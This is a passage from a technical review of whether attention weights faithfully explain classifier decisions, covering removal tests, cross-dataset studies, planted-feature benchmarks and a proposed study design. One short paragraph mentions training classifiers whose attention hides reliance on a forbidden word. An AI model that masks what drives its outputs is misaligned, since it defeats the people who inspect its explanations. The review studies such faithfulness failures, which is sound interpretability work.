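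Such training is bound to make heatmaps look more sensible, so Zhong and colleagues tested faithfulness separately. They masked one word at a time to find the word that most affected the classifier's confidence, then counted how many words a reader would have to check, from highest attention to lowest, to reach it. If masking "respect" has the largest effect, but "collaborator" has a weight of 0.5 and "respect" 0.3, the reader needs two checks. A second measure adds up the attention weights of all words ranked above the most influential one, giving 0.5 in this example.

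By these measures, ordinary attention was not faithful, but attention trained on concise annotations was. Zhong and colleagues limit this claim to concise annotations and some of their tasks. The measures suit sentences in which one word decides the answer, and would be of little use for a long review with many interchangeable clues.

This result contrasts with the mask-trained image classifiers, whose maps matched the objects far better but became only modestly more faithful. Training attention doesn't force the rest of the network to use the marked words, so a developer has to test whether each classifier does. Tutek and Šnajder also cite work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained classifiers to keep their attention away from chosen words without losing accuracy. Such training could hide a classifier's reliance on a forbidden word.

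### Whether the gains carry over

Hu and colleagues' experiments included both of Kitada and Iyatomi's training methods, so they show whether a higher correlation with gradients leads to better results when words are removed. On SST, the scores were:

| Attention | Comprehensiveness, simple recurrent network | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness, LSTM | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.744 | 0.001 | 5.182 | 0.255 |
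| Adversarial | 3.118 | 0.000 | 2.129 | 0.004 |
| Adversarial, from differences | 4.788 | 0.000 | 5.176 | 0.004 |
| SEAT | 6.016 | 0.000 | 5.435 | 0.000 |

Hu and colleagues report comprehensiveness scores above 1, which the usual definition doesn't allow, so they must have used another scale, and only the order of the scores is meaningful. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. On SST, adversarial training greatly improved the correlation with gradients and also improved sufficiency, but it lowered comprehensiveness or left it the same. On IMDb, it raised comprehensiveness for both encoders. A gain on one test is therefore weak evidence of a gain on another, even for the same training method and dataset.

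SEAT did better than ordinary attention on both measures. This is stronger evidence for SEAT than its stability is, although comprehensiveness on SST improved by only about 5%.

As with the mask-trained image classifiers, a better score may also mean that the retrained classifier's predictions change more easily when words are deleted, not that its attention is more accurate. Chrysostomou and Aletras's results suggest that this accounts for some of their gain, because task scaling also improved Integrated Gradients and other methods that don't use attention in most of the cases they tested. Deleting random words from the inputs to both the original and retrained classifiers would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

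## Comparisons across datasets and architectures, and the study still needed

A classifier's attention weights can explain its decisions well on one kind of data and poorly on another. The clearest example is in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, in which Yugwon Won tested a detector that classifies recordings as genuine or fake speech. The fakes were either synthetic speech or replayed recordings of real people.

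A large pretrained speech network processes the recording, and 13 of its layers each supply one vector. 152 acoustic measurements, such as irregularities in the voice and traces of the recording equipment, determine how much attention each layer gets. Because the weights apply to layers rather than stretches of speech, they can't show a listener which moment sounded fake.

Won set one layer at a time to zero in the attention mechanism and recorded how much the equal error rate rose. This is the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech. For replayed speech, removing layers with more attention raised the error rate more (rank correlation +0.62, p = 0.03). For synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28 (p = 0.35), which is no evidence of a relationship. Yet the attention map barely changed when Won resampled the test recordings, with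 an average rank correlation of 0.99 between the resulting maps.

These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 13 layers. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.10 to 0.87 for replayed speech and from −0.72 to 0.32 for synthetic speech. The difference between the two correlations would be significant (p ≈ 0.02) if the layers were independent observations, but neighbouring layers carry overlapping information. Won also trained the detector with a single random seed, so a retrained detector might not show the same contrast.

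The error rate is also an indirect measure of what the output depends on. The detector's final layers receive a plain average of the 13 layers as well as the attended information, so Won could remove all the attended information. This raised the error rate for replayed speech from 2.00% to 2.76% but lowered it for synthetic speech from 2.19% to 1.52%. Where the attended information increases errors overall, removing an influential layer can reduce them. The correlation could then be negative even if the weights ranked the layers perfectly by influence. Measuring the change in the logit would avoid this problem.

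### Reviews from a different source

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, tested whether explanations stay faithful when a classifier meets unfamiliar data. They fine-tuned BERT on one set of reviews, then applied it to new reviews from the same source and from two others. They scored each explanation by its comprehensiveness, as a share of the drop in confidence for a blank input, and counted any rise in confidence as zero. If the confidence is 0.9 for the full text, 0.7 without the top words and 0.5 for a blank input, the score is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. They averaged the scores for the top 2, 10, 20 and 50% of the words. On the binary datasets, the results were:

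| Training data | Test data | Random words | Attention | Attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SST | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| SST | IMDb | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| SST | Yelp | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| IMDb | IMDb | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| IMDb | SST | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| IMDb | Yelp | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Yelp | Yelp | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Yelp | SST | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Yelp | IMDb | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

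Many explanations scored higher on unfamiliar data, although Chrysostomou and Aletras had expected lower scores. For the classifier trained on Yelp, DeepLIFT scored 0.16 on Yelp, 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDb. The scores for random words rose by almost the same amount, so DeepLIFT scored 0.04 above them on all three datasets. The classifier was easier to disturb on the unfamiliar data, and the explanations had not improved. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend judging an explanation by how far its score exceeds that of a random one.

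By that standard, attention did best on IMDb reviews, where its lead was 0.10 to 0.15 whichever dataset the classifier had trained on. On SST sentences, the lead was only 0.01 to 0.05. The source of the test texts mattered more than whether the classifier had seen similar texts in training. Text length may explain part of the difference, because the top 2% of a 19-word sentence is less than one word.

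In separate experiments on Amazon reviews with three classes, the classifier mattered more. With a classifier trained on reviews of pantry products, attention scored 0.31 against 0.20 for random words on pantry reviews, and 0.40 against 0.24 on reviews of musical instruments. With a classifier trained on instrument reviews, attention scored 0.22 against 0.27 for random words on pantry reviews, and no better than random on instrument reviews. The architecture and the test texts were the same, so the difference must come from what each classifier had learned. Only repeated training with different seeds can separate the influence of the training data from chance.

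Attention multiplied by its gradient beat random words in all 18 combinations of training and test data, while attention alone failed to do so in three.

*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) repeated the comparison on the same six datasets and usually found higher scores on familiar data, with Yelp as the exception. Raw scores therefore do not move in a consistent direction on unfamiliar data, which is another reason to compare them with a random ranking.

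Chrysostomou and Aletras also trained a second classifier on only the top words. On SST, Integrated Gradients scored slightly better than attention in the removal test (0.26 against 0.22), but attention's top words produced a better second classifier (F1 of 81.1 against 76.8). Across all datasets, the results of the two tests had no clear relationship. As in Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with a simpler model, words can help a second classifier without having influenced the first.

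### The same test on several kinds of data

Comparing raw removal scores between datasets can mislead even without a shift in the data. Firmawan and Darnoto masked the five highest-ranked tokens in IMDb reviews and in tweets. They found smaller changes on tweets and concluded that explanations were less faithful there. But five tokens are about 2% of an average review in their data and 24% of an average tweet, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

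They also report a "cross-domain consistency" of 0.36 to 0.47 for attention and 0.55 to 0.64 for SHAP on 50 neutral sentences. They define it as the correlation between SHAP and attention, but that would give one value per model, not one for each method. The figures most likely compare each method's ranking of words in the sentiment classifier with its ranking in the hate speech classifier. If so, a low correlation would not be a flaw, because classifiers trained for different tasks should rely on different words.

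Liu and colleagues ran their polarity test more widely, on nine datasets and eight architectures. Attention failed the test more often in transformers than in simple attention models, but the transformers were tested only on questions about images, while most of the simple models classified text. Attention failed almost as often in one of the simple image models as in the transformers, so the task may explain much of the apparent effect of architecture.

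Another of their experiments better isolates the effect of architecture. They added non-linear layers to four text classifiers and found that violations became more common with depth for almost every explanation method, on both SST and Yelp. This agrees with the theory that a weight at the pooling step is less informative about the decision when more processing follows it.

Findings about other explanation methods don't necessarily carry over either. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested 11 existing methods, some based on attention, on models that answer questions about X-rays. None was consistently faithful, and Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, both commonly used for image classifiers, did poorly.

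*DeepFaith* (2025) uses one protocol, with ten measures of faithfulness, to compare explanation methods on images, text and tables. However, those methods use gradients or altered inputs, not attention weights. A limited search found no study that applies one protocol to attention weights in sentiment, image and recommender classifiers.

### Planting features of known importance

Removal tests on natural data have no ground truth to check against. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) creates one by altering the data before training. The experimenter keeps each binary label with probability $r$ and flips it otherwise, so the original features allow an accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. The experimenter then adds a new feature that depends on the new label. Any classifier whose expected accuracy exceeds the limit must be using that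 feature.

For film reviews, one could set $r$ to 0.5, which makes the labels random, then insert "Tuesday" into every review labelled positive and "Thursday" into every review labelled negative. A classifier that gets 95% of new reviews right must be relying on those words. With $r$ at 0.7, the original words can still give an accuracy of up to 70%, so the classifier may learn to use both the original and the inserted words.

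Changing the labels is essential. Earlier researchers had edited photos of dogs and birds so that the background perfectly matched the label, and assumed that the classifier would use only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a classifier trained on such photos could be highly accurate using the background alone, the animal alone or both, so an explanation that highlighted the animal might have been right.

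A classifier can also base its decision on the absence of a feature. If only positive images have a watermark, it can answer "no" because the watermark is missing. Zhou and colleagues handle this by also counting the place where the watermark would have been. Text has no such place, so the example above gives each class its own word. The classifier might still rely only on "Tuesday", so the experimenter should delete "Thursday" from some reviews to check that it matters.

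Zhou and colleagues trained 100 bird classifiers on altered images, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five explanation methods they tested consistently assigned nearly all the importance to the altered region. SHAP did best, with 69% of the importance in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. These classifiers had no attention mechanism, but the researchers also tested attention with planted features and reported failures for the methods they covered.

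Delaunay instead planted rules by instructing language models to classify a medical note as urgent if it contained certain code words. One model almost never followed the rule, so Delaunay explained only decisions that did. When either of two code words was enough to make a note urgent, those words made up only 64% of the words that leave-one-out ranked highest, compared with 97 to 99% for the two versions of SHAP. When the rule required both words, every method did well.

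Delaunay then tried to recover the rule from how pairs of words interacted. When either word alone was enough, this worked in 97.5% of cases with logits and 87.7% with probabilities. When both words were necessary, it worked in 91.1% of cases with logits and 100% with probabilities. The better scale depends on the kind of evidence, so a study should record both.

The tests also need checking. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, applied existing measures of faithfulness to decision trees, whose workings are fully visible, and concluded that the measures were too unreliable for real use. A tree's output jumps when an input crosses a threshold, so the measures may behave differently on neural networks. For attention, a better starting point is a pooling classifier with a non-contextual encoder and a linear output. The removal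 formula gives the exact effect of every input to this classifier, so a test that fails on it can't be trusted on a transformer.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) sets four requirements for a good test: it should leave the classifier unchanged, keep the inputs similar to the originals, have a known right answer, and use a score that responds to changes in the explanation. Planted data provide the known answer that natural data lack, but the classifier has then learned an artificial task, so a study needs both kinds of data. *XAI-Units* (2025) offers datasets and models with known behaviour, which could help check the code before the main experiment.

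### Classifiers and controls

A study that could support a general claim about binary classifiers would vary the following:

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Domain | Sentiment, image, recommender |
| Datasets | Eight per domain |
| Encoder | Non-contextual, contextual |
| Output layers | Linear, non-linear |
| Training | Ordinary, label smoothing |
| Random seeds | Five |

This requires 960 trained networks (24 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 5), most of which can be small. All should use the same attention pooling, so that differences between encoders can't come from how the weights are computed. Large transformers with many heads would need a follow-up study, because they have no single set of weights to test.

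The study would then compute three versions of each trained network's probabilities: the original, one with a single fitted temperature, and one with a separate temperature for each level of removal, as in ReCalX. This requires no further training.

Four controls would make the results interpretable:

- A random ranking shows how much the output changes when any input is removed.
- A classifier trained with equal weights shows whether the task benefits from learned attention.
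- Attention multiplied by its gradient shows how much better a cheap alternative does on the same classifier.
- Planted features show whether the weights find an input that the classifier is known to use.

The versions with planted cues should include both redundant cues and cues that matter only in combination. In a recommender, the experimenter could add an invented film to some users' histories and make the label depend on it.

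### Measuring the effect of removal

One suitable main score is how close the most attended input comes to being the one that supports the decision most:

$$F = \frac{\bar E_{\text{top}} - \bar E_{\text{random}}}{\bar E_{\text{best}} - \bar E_{\text{random}}}$$

$E_{\text{top}}$ is the fall in the predicted class's logit after removing the input with the largest attention weight. $E_{\text{random}}$ is the average fall from removing one input, taken over all inputs, and $E_{\text{best}}$ is the largest fall from removing any one input. The bars denote averages over the test cases. $F$ is 1 if removing the input with the largest attention weight always causes the largest fall, and 0 if choosing inputs by attention weight does no better than chance.

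In "what a waste", removing the most attended word weakens the decision more than removing any other word, so $F$ is 1. In "overlong but superb", the values are −0.63 for "but", −0.04 for the random average and 1.02 for "superb", which gives an $F$ of −0.56. A test set with just these two reviews would have an $F$ of 0.54.

Temperature scaling divides every term in $F$ by the same number, so it can't change $F$. It can change the same score computed from probabilities, because probabilities saturate near 0 and 1. Reporting both scores would show how much of an apparent calibration effect comes from using probabilities.

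The experimenter should remove inputs both by setting their attention weights to zero and by deleting them before the encoder. If $F$ is high when the weights are set to zero but low when the inputs are deleted, the encoder has moved information between positions.

Removing one input at a time misses redundant evidence, so the researchers should also remove the top tenth of the inputs and count how many removals flip the decision. Since such criteria can conflict, they should choose the main one before seeing the results. On large tissue slides, they could remove blocks of neighbouring patches instead of single ones.

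### Why more seeds and test cases are not enough

A claim about sentiment classifiers in general has to hold on datasets that nobody has tested yet. The simplest check is a sign test, which counts the datasets on which attention beats a random ranking. If attention were equally likely to win or lose on each dataset, it would win on all $n$ with probability $1/2^n$, which is 6.25% for four datasets and 3.1% for five. A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore requires at least five datasets, even if attention wins on every one.

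Requiring unanimity makes the test easy to fail. Suppose that attention really does beat a random ranking on 80% of all datasets:

| Datasets tested | Wins needed | Probability by chance | Probability of enough wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.1% | 33% |
| 8 | 7 | 3.5% | 50% |
| 11 | 9 | 3.3% | 62% |
| 24 | 17 | 3.2% | 91% |

With eight datasets per domain, the study would have a good chance of supporting a claim about the three domains combined, but only an even chance of supporting one about any single domain.

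More seeds or test cases can't make up for a lack of datasets. If $D$ datasets each have $S$ seeds and $N$ test cases, the variance of the average score is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_D^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{DS} + \frac{\sigma_N^2}{DN}$$

where the three σ's are the standard deviations between datasets, seeds and test cases. Suppose they are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. Two datasets with 10 seeds and 1,000 test cases each give a standard error of 0.072. Using 100 seeds and 10,000 test cases lowers it only to 0.071, because the difference between datasets remains. Eight datasets with 5 seeds and 500 test cases give 0.037.

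The datasets also have to differ enough to count as separate evidence. Two samples of MovieLens ratings would probably share most of their peculiarities. The researchers should choose the datasets in advance and keep those on which attention turns out not to matter, since dropping them would make attention look more reliable than it is.

### Separating calibration, confidence and architecture

As with the film recommender, separating overconfidence from confidence requires groups of predictions with the same confidence but different accuracy. For other classifiers, the groups might be slides from different hospitals, or short and long reviews. Each group needs a few hundred predictions; with 400, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

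A regression can combine these comparisons. For a group $g$ of predictions from one trained network,

$$F_g = \beta_0 + \beta_1 M_g + \beta_2 C_g + \beta_3 X + \beta_4 Q + u + v + \varepsilon_g$$

$C_g$ is the group's average confidence, and $M_g$ is $C_g$ minus the group's accuracy. $X$ is 1 for a contextual encoder, $Q$ is 1 for a non-linear output layer, and each is 0 otherwise. The terms $u$ and $v$ allow for differences between datasets and between trained networks, and $\varepsilon_g$ is the remaining error. The coefficient $\beta_1$ estimates how $F$ changes with overconfidence when confidence and architecture stay the same. It should be allowed to vary between datasets, because otherwise thousands of groups from a few datasets would make the estimate look far too precise.

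Confidence and accuracy here should come from the original probabilities. The recalibrated versions should not be added as extra observations, because recalibration changes $M_g$ and $C_g$ but not $F$. A separate comparison can use those versions to show how much the *probability* version of the score changes while the weights and logits stay fixed.

Even a clear $\beta_1$ would not prove that overconfidence makes attention unreliable, because overconfident groups contain more mistakes and attention may be worse when the classifier is wrong. Repeating the analysis with only the correct predictions would help check this. The networks trained with label smoothing provide a second test of whether a training change that improves calibration also raises $F$ on the same dataset. Label smoothing also changes the encoder, so the two results together would be more convincing than either alone.

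### Results that would support each conclusion

| Conclusion | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Overconfidence goes with less reliable attention | At equal confidence, $F$ is lower in overconfident groups on most datasets, and training that improves calibration raises it |
| Saturation creates the apparent link | Effects shrink with confidence in probabilities but not in logits, and $F$ doesn't depend on overconfidence at equal confidence |
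| Confident decisions rest on redundant evidence | Effects of single removals shrink in logits too, whether or not the classifier is overconfident, but removing many similar inputs has a large effect |
| Contextual encoders make attention unreliable | On the same datasets, $F$ is high without context and low with it, mainly when the experimenter deletes inputs before the encoder |
| Reliability depends mostly on the data | $F$ differs more between datasets than between encoders, and the differences recur across seeds |
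| Attention finds influential inputs but not their direction | The most attended inputs have large effects of either sign, and multiplying by the gradient raises $F$ sharply |

Several of these could be true at once. Existing evidence gives the most reason to expect that the encoder will have an effect, that results will differ greatly between datasets, and that using the gradient will clearly help. It is unknown how much of the trend with confidence remains when measured in logits, and there is little basis for predicting the sign of $\beta_1$.

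A non-significant $\beta_1$ would not show that calibration doesn't matter. To show that, the researchers would have to state in advance what range of differences they regard as negligible, and then find that the whole confidence interval lies within it. With eight datasets and a standard error of 0.037, the 95% interval extends about 0.09 on either side of the estimate. An estimate of zero would therefore rule out a difference in $F$ of 0.1, but not one of 0.05.
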